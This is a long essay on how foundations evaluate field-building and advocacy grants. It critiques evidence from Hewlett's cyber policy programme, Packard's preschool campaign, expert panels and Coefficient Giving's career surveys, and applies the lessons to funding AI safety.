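| Think tanks | Grants helped to create new groups, whose researchers testified to Congress or took government jobs | Their influence was hard to trace, and it was unclear whether they had the money to survive |
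| Communication | Journalists and the public had better information | Interviewees disagreed on whether policymakers and the public understood the issues better |
| Other funders | It made sense for Hewlett to go first | Its large early grants may have deterred others |

Low demand for graduates is a serious problem because good jobs were the result Hewlett had said it wanted most. A funder that counted only degree programmes and students would have seen enrolment rise but missed the low demand, and might have paid universities to train people for jobs that didn't exist.

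The doubts about think tanks also bear on Hewlett's aim, described in its retrospective *The Cyber Initiative*, of leaving behind a field that could stand on its own. The foundation had sought to attract other funders since 2014, but progress was slow in 2016 and the think tanks' future was still uncertain in 2023. Staff nevertheless predicted in their closing statement, *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, that what they and others had built "will persist and thrive", a more confident view than that of the evaluation they had commissioned.

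### From "a role" to "indispensable"

The same statement contains Hewlett's strongest causal claim, that the programme was "indispensable" in building the field. Staff conceded that "proving that is more challenging". They said the grants had both generated a wave of interest and benefited from one.

For support, the Hewlett Foundation cited Informing Change, which had written that the evidence "strongly supports" most grantees' assessment of the programme. In the evaluation's executive summary, the assessment is that Hewlett had "significant impacts" on cyber policy. In the closing statement, it is that Hewlett played "a unique and critical role" in building the field. On the web page that introduces the evaluation, the Hewlett Foundation says only that it "played a role". A funder could play a role, or even have significant impacts, in a field that would have developed without it, whereas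 "indispensable" means that the field would not have.

Some of the praise in the evaluation counts against the strongest claim. Informing Change quotes a field expert as saying that Hewlett enabled a more productive and inclusive response to "the inevitable growth of the field", a phrase the evaluators inserted in brackets. If the growth was inevitable, the grants improved or accelerated it rather than causing it, though that may well have been worth $163.6 million.

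Grantees know more about what their own organisations would have done without a grant than about what others would have done. One told the evaluators that without Hewlett "we wouldn't have started in the field", and that the money had allowed the organisation to hire people without having to raise funds immediately. This is good evidence about that organisation, because its leader knows what else it was planning and which other donors it had approached. She is much less likely to know whether other organisations would have hired the same people or done similar work.

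Grantees also have reasons to speak well of their funder. They told Informing Change of their "immense gratitude", and although the cyber programme was ending, Hewlett might still fund their other work. It has since returned to a related subject. The Quantum Insider's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100 Million Initiative Supporting Quantum and Emerging Technology Security*, a press release from 2026, announces a five-year programme that includes AI. Its exploratory grants went to the Hoover Institution at Stanford, one of the universities that had received $15 million for cyber policy, among others.

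Interviewing more grantees may not solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that a programme was essential, and each grantee is 95% likely to call it essential if it was and 85% likely to if it wasn't. One favourable interview should raise her confidence to about 53%. Twenty would raise it to about 90% if the grantees' errors were independent. But if all 20 grantees feel the same gratitude and hope for future grants, the other 19 interviews may add almost nothing.

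### A rising wave of interest

Growing public interest could also explain almost everything Hewlett counted as success. Suppose a field has 100 experts when a foundation starts funding it and 400 ten years later. If it would have reached 350 without the grants, they added 50 experts, but someone who simply compared the two totals would credit the grants with 300.

Foundations are especially likely to make this mistake because they often enter fields that are already growing. Garcia and colleagues wrote that media attention to cyber threats had increased sharply in the previous two years. Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance had attracted enormous public interest, and the US military planned to expand its Cyber Command from 900 people to several thousand. They saw the public interest as an opportunity. That was a sensible reason to start, but it was also a reason to expect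 the field to grow without Hewlett. The board then cited a further rise in interest when it renewed the programme early, so Hewlett's grants followed rising interest at least twice.

Evidence from outside the programme shows a similar pattern. The GDELT Project's *TV News Mentions Of Cyber Accelerated Since December 2014 But Not Soaring* reports that mentions of cyber on three American news channels surged in December 2014 and stayed above their earlier level for nearly a decade. Hewlett's first grants were probably too recent to have caused the surge. Garrett Graff's history, which the Hewlett Foundation commissioned, traces the incidents and wake-up calls that changed government and corporate policy starting in 1997, 17 years before the programme began.

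Hewlett's best defence is that the surge of interest in cybersecurity mostly brought money for other things. The Defense Department was reportedly going to spend $23 billion on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2019, but officials told Hewlett's staff that little or none of it was going into long-term policy frameworks. Without Hewlett's grants, independent policy research might have remained scarce even as attacks made the news. The shortage of other donors throughout the programme seems to support this.

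However, some interviewees in 2023 thought that Hewlett's large early grants had made other funders feel unnecessary. If so, some of those funders might have paid for similar work had Hewlett stayed out or invited them in as partners, and the programme would look less indispensable. The 2014 memo offers a little evidence against this, since it reports that several funders had said before the first grant that they wanted to work on cybersecurity but were daunted by its size and complexity. An evaluator could have later asked those funders why they had stayed away.

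### Universities without a grant

Comparing grantees with other universities would have helped to separate the effect of the grants from that of public interest, which affected all of them. Hewlett made a start on such a comparison in 2020, when it hired Jodi Nelson and Claire McGuinness to evaluate its support for training. They mapped interdisciplinary cyber programmes at American universities with and without Hewlett grants, and identified common obstacles such as tenure decisions that don't reward interdisciplinary work.

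To estimate what the grants added, evaluators would also need to know how enrolment and graduates' jobs had changed in both groups since before 2014. The Hewlett Foundation later commissioned a grantee, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, to compare 17 degree programmes. The study could suggest how to teach the subject, but because all 17 programmes belonged to grantees, it couldn't show what would have happened without the grants.

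Even good data on the other universities would be hard to interpret. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were already strong in computer science, so they might have grown faster than average without Hewlett's grants. The grants may also have affected growth elsewhere, since the Hewlett Foundation argued that they encouraged other universities to establish their own centres. That is plausible, but it would let Hewlett take credit for growth at any university, whether or not it had paid for it. An evaluator could test the argument by checking when the other universities began planning their centres and whether their proposals mention the funded ones. Plans that predate the grants, or proposals that cite only student demand and recent attacks, would count against it.

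### What the news coverage adds

Sean Aday and colleagues at George Washington University produced Hewlett's least subjective evidence, a series of studies of news coverage. Anyone can recheck published stories, and journalists don't write them to please an evaluator. According to the Hewlett Foundation's interview with Aday about the first study, which covers 2014 to 2017, coverage became more common but mostly described events such as hacks. Stories about policy were relatively rare, though newspapers published noticeably more of them in the first half of 2017.

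According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Getting past hacks and attacks*, more than 80% of the cyber stories from 2019 and 2020 were "substantive", the highest share so far. But the total number of cyber stories fell by 87% in 2020 as the pandemic and the election took over the news. The share of substantive stories can rise simply because newspapers publish fewer routine ones. If newspapers published 1,000 stories one year, half of them substantive, and 130 the next, 80% of them substantive, the number of substantive stories would fall from 500 to 104 even though their share rose.

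The studies are therefore decent evidence that the typical story got deeper, but they don't show that Hewlett's support for journalists was the reason. Reporters may have learned on the job, or the disputes over Russian interference and social media may have suited longer articles. The researchers could have compared journalists who attended Hewlett's training with colleagues on similar beats who didn't, using stories from before and after. Since keen reporters are more likely to sign up, the researchers would ideally have compared applicants who got a place on an oversubscribed course with those who didn't.

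### The five checks

The first evaluation does better than the last, mainly because it included more outsiders and came early enough to affect the money:

| Check | Camber Collective, 2016 | Informing Change, 2023 | News coverage studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Partly: written goals, but no thresholds | Partly: expected results from 2017, but no thresholds | Partly: a consistent measure, but no target |
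| Disinterested evidence | Partly: about half the interviewees were outsiders | Weakly: much of it came from grantees, staff and consultants | Mostly: published stories, though Hewlett paid for the studies |
| Denominator counted | Partly: the consultants deliberately over-sampled the three largest grants | Partly: it covered the whole programme, but through a sample of grantees | Mostly: stories from major outlets, good and bad |
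| Rival explanations tested | Weakly: some interviewees said the field was taking off | Weakly: no comparison with organisations that got no grant | No |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Yes, except for the large university grants | No, the programme was ending | Unclear |

Nelson and McGuinness's evaluation may also have changed whom Hewlett funded. They pointed out that Hewlett had funded no universities that mainly serve minority students, and in 2022 and 2023 Hewlett gave four such institutions $5 million to $6 million each. But Hewlett had launched a racial justice initiative in 2020, so it might have made these grants anyway.

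### Interviews about the lab

In the invented example, the professor, the two researchers and the organiser might all call the workshops essential to the new lab. The foundation should interview them in confidence and also talk to a colleague who competed with the lab for university money.

To see how much the wave explains, the foundation needs an outcome more common than a new lab, since a difference of one lab could easily be chance. Suppose the 180 participants came from 40 universities. A researcher could pick 40 others with similar departments and a similar amount of earlier work on AI safety, then check both groups' public course lists. If 14 universities in the first group and 12 in the second added an AI safety course within two years, the AI incident or some other widespread cause probably explains most of the new courses. If only 3 in the second group did, the workshops would be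 a more likely explanation, although the universities that sent participants may already have had keener staff.

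## Expert panels in foundations and in AI safety

Hewlett's evaluators got much of their information from people the foundation had funded. A foundation can instead question well-informed people it has never funded, or have several experts score a programme on a fixed scale. Both approaches are meant to make trained judgment more consistent and easier to check. This is hard in a field as small as AI safety, where the organisers of a 2023 expert survey already knew the people they asked.

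### Asking about preschool without mentioning it

In 2003 the Packard Foundation began a ten-year programme to secure good preschool places for all of California's three- and four-year-olds. By 2012 it had spent $77.1 million on 417 grants, according to its *Early Childhood Education in California* (2014). The grants paid for research, advocacy and model preschools in selected communities. Packard also paid the Harvard Family Research Project to evaluate the programme. The evaluators couldn't wait for a law to pass, so they looked for signs that the state's leaders were taking preschool more seriously.

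Advocacy evaluators invented the bellwether interview. A bellwether is an influential person whose job requires following many areas of policy, such as a newspaper editor or a governor's adviser, and whose views may indicate where politics is heading. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* gives two rules that distinguish the method from ordinary interviews. At least half of the interviewees must have no special connection to the issue, and none of them may know before the interview which issue the evaluators care about.

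The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added 30 at the local level. None had received Packard money. They came from six groups, which the Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* lists as policymakers, advocates, academics and think tanks, the media, business and funders. The interviewer first asked which three issues were at the top of California's policy agenda, making clear that they need not concern children. She raised universal preschool only later, asking whether the state should adopt it, who supported and opposed it, and how likely it was to happen within five years.

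Interviewers hide the subject of the evaluation because people are polite and like to seem informed. A legislator who knows that preschool evaluators are coming can read a briefing beforehand, and she will probably agree that preschool is important if asked, so her agreement is very weak evidence that it is a priority. To name preschool without a prompt, she has to choose it over other issues. If 40 leaders each picked three issues at random from a list of 30, about four would name preschool. If 15 named it, the issue would clearly have risen above most of the others.

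In California, the evaluators only partly hid the subject. Interviewees knew that the interview would be about education policy for children, and the name "Harvard Family Research Project" was also a hint. A post on AEA365, a blog for evaluators, describes a stricter version in which interviewees are told only that the interview will cover a range of policy issues. An evaluator who can't avoid giving a hint could also count mentions of another children's issue that nobody is campaigning for. The hint should make both issues come up more often, so only a difference between them would suggest that preschool had become more prominent.

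### What the bellwethers could not tell Packard

Even a perfectly disguised interview can show only how prominent an issue is, not who made it prominent. Coffman and Reed argue that when interviewees are unconnected to the issue, any awareness is more likely to come from advocacy than from personal experience. That is reasonable, but the advocacy could be anyone's. In June 2006, between the two rounds of interviews, California voters rejected Proposition 82, which would have created universal preschool. Education Week (2006) reported that support had fallen from 55% in March to about 41% just before the vote. A statewide campaign on preschool would have brought the subject to leaders' attention whether or not Packard had made any grants.

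Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009), in *Preschool for California's Children*, reported "considerable progress" at the programme's midpoint. They found that preschool was firmly on the state's agenda and that policymakers now supported an expansion that had previously had only nominal support. Besides the bellwethers, their evidence included media tracking and grantees' reports. But California did not have universal preschool by the target year, 2013. The state had created a new school grade in 2010, but only for four-year-olds with autumn birthdays. Packard acknowledged in 2014 that few three-year-olds had access to preschool and that quality had lagged.

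In 2021, California passed a law to extend the new grade gradually to all four-year-olds. The Packard Foundation's *Children, Families, and Communities Program* (2024) presents the law as the culmination of an effort that began in 2003. Its timeline gives the original goal as preschool for all four-year-olds, but both the 2009 evaluation and Packard's own 2014 account include three-year-olds in that goal. The 2024 version therefore narrows the goal to match the result. Packard may deserve some credit for the law, but so may Gavin Newsom, who became governor in 2019 and made preschool a top priority.

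Evaluators can also use these events to test the bellwethers' forecasts. Coffman and Reed say that bellwethers' opinions have "predictive value", and the interviewers asked for a five-year forecast. Any bellwether who said in 2005 or 2008 that universal preschool was very likely within five years was wrong. By scoring the forecasts, evaluators could find out whether legislators, journalists or business leaders predicted best, and give that group's opinions more weight next time.

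When a programme has a measurable goal, evaluators can rely more on measurement than on expert opinion. The William Penn Foundation hired the consultancy TCC Group to evaluate Pre-K for PA, a campaign begun in 2014 for state preschool funding in Pennsylvania. TCC Group's *Evaluating Impact* (2024) mentions bellwether interviews only as an occasional extra and bases its main conclusion on state budgets. Average annual spending was $139.5 million higher after the campaign began than before. When TCC Group instead compared Pennsylvania with Ohio, which had no similar campaign, the estimated effect fell to $70.4 million a year.

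Comparing Pennsylvania with a single state, Ohio, therefore halved the estimate, and even the lower figure may overstate the campaign's effect. In 2014 Pennsylvania elected a governor who had already promised to expand preschool, while Ohio had Republican governors throughout the campaign. In TCC Group's statistical model, anything else that changed in Pennsylvania and not in Ohio would count as the campaign's effect. But the campaign pressed every candidate for governor on preschool, so it may deserve credit for part of the new governor's contribution. TCC Group's staff sat in on the campaign's internal meetings and later led discussions for it, so the public budget figures are a valuable check on their impressions.

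### Rating politicians

The Harvard Family Research Project also developed policymaker ratings, in which advocates score each politician they hope to persuade. Counts of bills and co-sponsors seemed too crude to its evaluators, and advocates already know a great deal about who is friendly. At least three to five advocates use three scales:

| Score | Support for the issue | Influence over it | Confidence in the rating |
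|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of support, or opposition | Meets at most one of six criteria | A guess from unreliable information |
| 2 | Favourable in private | Meets two | An informed guess |
| 3 | Sometimes acts on it, in public or behind the scenes | Meets three or four, or sits on a key committee | Direct contact or a trusted source |
| 4 | A known champion who often takes the lead | Meets five or six, or holds a leading position | (not used) |

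The criteria for influence are membership in the majority party, expertise, seniority, reputation, a seat on a key committee and a formal leadership post. Most of these are on record, so an outsider could check them. The confidence scale is also useful because advocates have to use it to show when they are guessing. Coffman and Reed give the lowest confidence score to a rating based on what a politician says in a small meeting, where she claims to love the issue but feels pressure to be positive.

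The support scale is more vulnerable to wishful thinking, since advocates are rating people they are paid to win over. It also gives opponents and people who have never spoken on the subject the same score of 1, so a campaign that turned ten opponents neutral would show no progress. Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett's *Measuring Political Will* treats political will as a combination of a politician's opinion, its intensity and the importance she gives the issue. A senator may strongly favour preschool but put ten other issues first, and a single support score can easily miss this.

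Average support can also rise for reasons other than persuasion. If voters replace a hostile legislator with a sympathetic one, the score goes up even if the advocates never met either of them. The Packard Foundation's 2014 claim that the number of legislative champions for preschool had doubled since 2003 has this weakness. It is also hard to check, because the document it appears in draws on internal papers, evaluation reports, foundation staff and the lead evaluator. To separate persuasion from turnover, an evaluator could compare ratings only for politicians who were in office at both dates.

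Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) tested such ratings by asking people to rate the influence of advocacy groups on education laws and including a placebo organisation in the list. Respondents could tell the placebo from the real groups, which suggests they were not just guessing, and they usually kept their own position on a law separate from their ratings of influence. But they rated groups on the winning side as more effective overall. Those groups may have been more effective, or respondents may have inferred effectiveness from the victory, which would make the ratings a poor guide to who caused it.

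### Nine conditions for a successful campaign

A third approach is to have experts score the circumstances of a campaign. Consultants at Redstone Strategy Group developed one such framework with the Hewlett Foundation and others, and described it in *Assessing Advocacy*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article written partly in reply to Teles and Schmitt. The consultants agree that skilled advocates matter, but doubt that intuition alone can reliably judge a campaign. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only through prolonged practice in an environment regular enough to predict. Chess players have both, but a grantmaker in politics or field-building may wait years to learn how a single decision turned out.

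Redstone's experts score nine conditions from 1 (not at all present) to 5 (fully present). The conditions belong to three stages that a policy must pass through:

| Stage | Conditions | Which of them advocates can seldom change soon |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the agenda | Working institutions, an open policy window, a feasible solution | The first two |
| Adoption | A flexible plan, strong leaders, an influential coalition, a mobilised public, powerful champions inside government | None |
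| Implementation | An institution able and willing to carry out the policy | The only one |

To estimate the chance of success, Redstone averages the scores within each stage, turns each average into a probability and multiplies the probabilities of the stages that remain. It does this twice, once assuming no campaign and once assuming the campaign has its expected effects. The difference is the campaign's estimated contribution. A funder can multiply this difference by the policy's benefit and divide by the campaign's cost to get a return on investment.

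The formula varies from case to case, but a simple version treats a score of 1 as 0%, 3 as 50% and 5 as 100%. Take a campaign that scores 4 on average for the agenda, 3 for adoption and 4 for implementation. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 28%. If the scorers expect grants to raise the adoption score from 3 to 4, the chance becomes 42%, and the grants contribute 14 percentage points. If the scorers are too optimistic and the true rise is only half a point, the grants contribute 7 percentage points, so the half-point error doubles their apparent value.

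Multiplying the stages is sensible because, as Redstone argues, a brilliant campaign achieves little if nobody can implement its policy. But averaging within a stage allows high scores to offset the failure of an essential condition. Suppose the legislature has stopped functioning, which scores 1, while the policy window and the solution both score 5. The average is 3.7, so the simple version still gives the policy a 67% chance of reaching the legislature's agenda. Scorers could avoid this by using the lowest score in a stage when one condition is indispensable.

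The framework has been most convincing as a checklist. While scoring itself, the Western Energy Project, which campaigned to limit oil shale leasing on public land, noticed that the officials it was cultivating had no authority to deliver what it wanted, so it changed its targets. The framework's numerical claims are weaker. The campaign's estimated chance of success rose from about one in five to one in two once the project joined, and Redstone later estimated that non-profits had contributed around 60% to a law protecting the Wyoming Range from drilling. Nobody can observe either contribution, but a funder can test the forecasts of success by checking whether about seven in ten campaigns given a 70% chance win. Redstone recommends comparing estimates with outcomes, but illustrates its method with individual campaigns, none of which had failed.

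Redstone designed the nine conditions for getting policies adopted, so AI safety funders couldn't simply copy them. For field-building, the equivalents might be people who want to enter the field, senior researchers with time to train them, and paid jobs once they are trained. The multiplication would be worth keeping, because an average of high enrolment and low demand for graduates would have made Hewlett's cyber programme look acceptable.

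### The survey of 2023

The organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders in effective altruism (EA), ran a well-documented survey of AI safety experts. EA is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it has supplied many of AI safety's people and much of its money. The organisers sent questions to 54 experts, and 19 (35%) answered. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, analysed the replies.

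Every respondent was already worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Eight worked only on technical questions, eight only on governance and three on both. The people invited worked at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, several research groups and Coefficient Giving, so they included both funders and people who might need their money. Justen and colleagues warned that the results represent the experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA employees" rather than the whole field.

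This is almost the reverse of a bellwether sample, since everyone had a connection to AI safety and knew the subject. That was appropriate for some questions, such as which skills the field needs, because people who run and staff safety projects are well placed to know what they lack. The respondents thought the field most needed information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students. The governance and technical groups both ranked information security first or tied for first, which is somewhat reassuring, though both groups were tiny.

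The panel was poorly suited to other questions. The organisers asked whether engaging with EA generally makes people's AI safety work better or worse. The fourteen people who answered leaned towards "better", with a mean of 4.9 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. But an EA organisation had chosen whom to ask, and Justen et al. pointed out that their colleagues were less likely to know experts who think EA makes the work worse. More replies from the same list would not have corrected this bias.

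When asked what was going badly, the panel's respondents mentioned unhelpful research, the lack of workable plans and even too much funding. They also disagreed widely about what share of EA's resources should go to AI safety, with answers from about 20% to about 100%. A shared outlook can't explain disagreement in such a similar group, so a funder can infer that the question is open even among people with the same basic worries.

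The results are now mainly of historical interest because funding has since grown so quickly that the field's shortages may have changed a lot. Some answers also contained predictions that could have been scored. About five respondents thought the next few months were an especially good time to influence policy, four or five said the next one to two years were critical for the field, and about eight expected opportunities to last five to ten years. The one-to-two-year period ended in 2025, but nobody had specified what would show that it had been critical. A new survey could ask for dated forecasts that anyone can check, such as the number of universities with an AI safety lab by the end of 2028.

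### What 19 similar opinions are worth

Averaging many opinions works well only when the judges make different mistakes, because then some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose each of n judges gives a score equal to the truth plus an error, where each error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 they are identical.

The variance of the sum of the errors is the n individual variances plus a term r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

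variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but r does not. The variance of the mean can therefore never fall below r × s², however many judges take part. If r is 0.5, the variance for 19 judges is about 0.53 × s². Roughly 1.9 independent judges would do equally well. The number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent depends much more on r than on its size:

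| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 19 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 54 | 54 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

At r = 0.5, replies from all 54 experts in the 2023 survey would have been equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges instead of 1.9. In that case, the low response rate reduced precision only slightly, though the people who answered may have differed systematically from those who didn't. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but a funder could estimate r by asking its experts to forecast many measurable outcomes, such as next year's applications to SPAR, and checking how often they err in the same direction.

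Correlated errors also make a panel look more certain than it is. Judges who share mistakes tend to give similar scores, so the variance within the panel averages only s² × (1 − r). In the EA question, the standard deviation of the 14 answers was 1.0. If the experts' errors were independent, the mean of 4.9 would have a standard error of about 0.27. If r were 0.5, the true standard error would be about 1.0, nearly four times as large, and the panel could easily be wrong about whether EA helps at all. A funder could not detect this correlation from the 14 answers alone.

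A bias shared by all the judges is worse than correlated errors, which could go in either direction, because it pushes every score the same way. If each of 19 experts overrates field-building by one point because they have all built their careers on it, their mean will be one point too high, and averaging 1,900 such experts would not reduce the error. Detecting the bias requires judges who don't share it or evidence from outside the panel.

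### Expertise against independence

Outsiders added to a panel to correct its bias may not be able to judge the work. Someone who has never trained a neural network will struggle to tell whether a paper on the inner workings of AI models is a breakthrough or a rediscovery. Outsiders may instead judge the paper by its authors' universities or its citation count, which would give a panel of outsiders a shared bias of its own. Some outsiders also dismiss catastrophic risk from AI without having studied the arguments. A funder that gave outsiders an equal vote on technical research might only replace the experts' mistakes with mistakes caused by a lack of expertise.

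This is a good objection to replacing insiders, but a much weaker one to adding a few outsiders. Suppose a panel has ten insiders, each with an error variance of s², and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their mean is 0.55 × s², and ten more insiders would reduce it to 0.525 × s². If the funder instead adds one outsider, whose errors have twice the variance of an insider's but are uncorrelated with theirs, and gives her opinion a weight of about 22%, the variance falls to 0.43 × s². That is lower than any number of extra insiders could make it. This advantage disappears if the variance of her errors is more than about 5.5 times an insider's, which is quite possible on a difficult technical question.

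The funder should therefore choose experts separately for each question. Safety researchers are the best judges of whether a lab's research plan is sound. Machine-learning researchers who work on other subjects can check much of the same technical work and have less reason to want AI safety to grow. Questions about influence need different experts. A congressional aide knows whether her office used a grantee's proposal, and a head of department knows why the university approved a new post, even if neither understands the research.

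Bellwether interviews could also work well for evaluating outreach. The respondents in 2023 wanted the field to reach more machine learning academics, but an evaluator can't learn what those academics think by asking AI safety experts. She could instead ask 40 of the academics which three problems their discipline should work on next, without mentioning safety, and repeat the interviews two years later. News about AI would also affect their answers, so she would need to compare academics the outreach had reached with similar ones it hadn't.

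### The five checks

The bellwether interviews come out ahead on the second check, which is the one they were designed for:

| Check | Bellwether interviews, California | Nine-condition scoring | AI safety survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Partly: Packard had a dated goal, but later described it more narrowly | Mostly: the conditions are fixed, though the formula varies | No, the organisers wanted advice and set no standard |
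| Disinterested evidence | Mostly: nobody had Packard money, though some were advocates or funders | Weakly: campaigners and their funders may do the scoring | No, every respondent already worked on AI safety |
| Denominator counted | Partly: leaders from many sectors, whom subject experts had nominated | Partly: it can cover failures, but the published examples include none | No, 19 people from a list of the organisers' contacts |
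| Rival explanations tested | Weakly: the interviews could not separate the grants from the ballot campaign | Partly: it separates circumstances from the campaign's work, but by estimate | No |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Partly: the findings informed Packard's strategy midway | Yes, a low score can stop a grant before it begins | Unclear |

The survey is a poor evaluation of past grants, but this is no criticism of its organisers, who never claimed it was one. The weakness would matter if a funder cited such a survey as evidence that its field-building had worked.

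On the fifth check, foundations have often been reluctant to let any verdict have painful consequences. In interviews with the Harvard Family Research Project, staff of the California Endowment said they wanted to get away from the idea that evaluation is punitive. Thomas Kelly of the Annie E. Casey Foundation admitted that its expectations for measuring advocates' work had been fairly low, and wanted funders to "challenge the assumption that all advocacy is good". A panel can do that only if the foundation asks it whether the money would do more good elsewhere, as well as how to improve the work.

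### A panel for the workshops

In the invented example, the foundation could recruit seven judges within its three months. Three are AI safety researchers with no ties to the organiser or the foundation, three are computer scientists who work on other subjects, and one is an administrator who has set up labs at other universities. The foundation sends them files on ten field-building projects without telling them which is up for renewal. One file is a placebo, an invented project with a well-designed brochure and no results. The judges know that one of the files is invented, so nobody can later complain of being tricked.

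Each judge scores the files alone before the group meets, because a confident first speaker would make everyone's errors more alike. The safety researchers assess the new lab's research plan, and the computer scientists assess whether the workshops taught anything that participants couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. The administrator estimates how long a university usually takes to plan, approve and staff a lab of this size. If she estimates three years and the lab opened two years after the workshop, the professor probably began working on it before the workshop.

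The foundation also writes down in advance that it will refuse the second grant if the workshops rank in the bottom third of the nine real projects, or if the judges score them no higher than the placebo. In such a small field, some judges will recognise the lab even with the names removed. They should say so on the form, so the foundation can check whether they scored the workshops higher than the judges who didn't recognise the lab.

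## Coefficient Giving's surveys of career influences

Coefficient Giving has twice surveyed people who work on AI and other catastrophic risks, or may soon do so, to learn what led them there. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. This is good evidence that many people mention funded programmes when explaining their careers, but much weaker evidence that the field would be smaller without those programmes, because the surveys left out nearly everyone who went through them and then did something else.

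Asya Bergal reported the 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She is on the team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025 and now works mostly on AI. She wrote the post to persuade more people to take up field-building, which she calls capacity-building, and the surveys are her main large-scale evidence that it works.

### Whom the first survey reached

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) and six companion posts explain the method and results. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the goal was to make better-informed grants to support such people and increase their number.

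People could take part only by invitation. Advisers recommended people who did, or wanted to do, "longtermist" work, which gives priority to humanity's long-run future. In practice this mostly meant work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the EA movement. Advisers also had to believe that the person's career had unusually high expected value. As a guide, they were asked to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being shut out of the field.

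Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) responded, compared with 35% for the 2023 survey of AI safety experts. Respondents received $200 each for what probably took around three hours. The high response rate leaves little room for bias from people who didn't reply, but it can't correct a biased invitation list. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, and an adviser at a training programme presumably knows its successful graduates better than people who succeeded without it.

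### Why the main question came without a list

The 2020 survey first asked respondents to think of anything since their teenage years that had raised their expected positive impact on the world, compared with peers of similar ability and background. It asked them not to limit themselves to EA. They then chose the four factors that had mattered most. They did not see a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places until later, when they rated how much each had helped or hindered them.

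The order matters because a list works like a leading question. Someone who sees an organisation's name and the question "did this help you?" may instead answer whether she likes it. The 2020 results suggest this happened. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures based on the list, but 13th or 15th on those based on open questions. Local and student EA groups came first or tied for first when respondents had no list, and fourth or seventh when they had one. Rose and Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and the survey wasn't anonymous to the funder.

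A list can also remind people of real influences they had forgotten, so the open question isn't better in every way. The two kinds of answer conflicted for about 20% of a sample of 50 respondents, who named one organisation, work or forum among their top four factors, then later ranked a different one above it. The open question removes only part of the prompting, because a person who has agreed to spend three hours on a funder's survey about EA will probably have EA in mind when she thinks back over her life.

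Even so, about half of the 867 factors that respondents listed in 2020, including supportive families and a naturally altruistic outlook, had no clear link to EA. The best feature of the design is that a funded programme had to compete with everything else in a person's life for one of four places.

### What people named in 2023

The second survey used a similar open question about the four main influences on respondents' current careers. These are some of the answers from its 329 respondents:

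| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing on EA | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an early online course | 5 | 2% |

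The 60% figure is the share of people who named at least one funded programme, and each person could name four influences. If all 329 people named four, they gave 1,316 answers. If the roughly 197 people who named a funded programme each named only one, funded programmes made up just 15% of the answers. The same data could then be reported as 60% of people or 15% of influences, and the 60% figure sounds far more impressive.

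Bergal also acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving ran the survey. She writes that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she gives no corrected figure. The correction could be large. If 100 of the 329 respondents had come through grantees and 95 of them had named a funded programme, the total would have reached 60% even if only 45% of the other 229 had named one.

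The results also mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating them as current. In 2025, Coefficient Giving cited MATS and BlueDot's courses as examples of successful training, but hardly anyone had named MATS or the early online course two years earlier. Both were new then, so this doesn't show that they failed. It does mean that the 60% figure is mostly evidence about student groups, career advice and conferences, and is only weak evidence for the value of the training programmes that now receive some of the team's largest grants.

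Others can repeat the number without these caveats. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide, uses the survey to argue that "fieldbuilding works". Its main text puts the figure at "over 60%" and doesn't mention how the funder found its respondents. 80,000 Hours is a grantee and was the second most common answer in the survey. Its guide also thanks Bergal for comments on a draft. The guide accepts that advances in AI caused some of the field's growth, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. That may be true, but the survey can't separate the two causes, since a student who joined a group because AI was in the news would probably name the group.

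### An outcome harvest without the outside check

The surveys resemble an outcome harvest because they start with a person's move into the field and work back to its causes. The open question also lets respondents name unexpected causes, though the 2020 survey found few. The most notable was the blog *Wait But Why*, which wasn't on the list of 34 but had been important to a few respondents.

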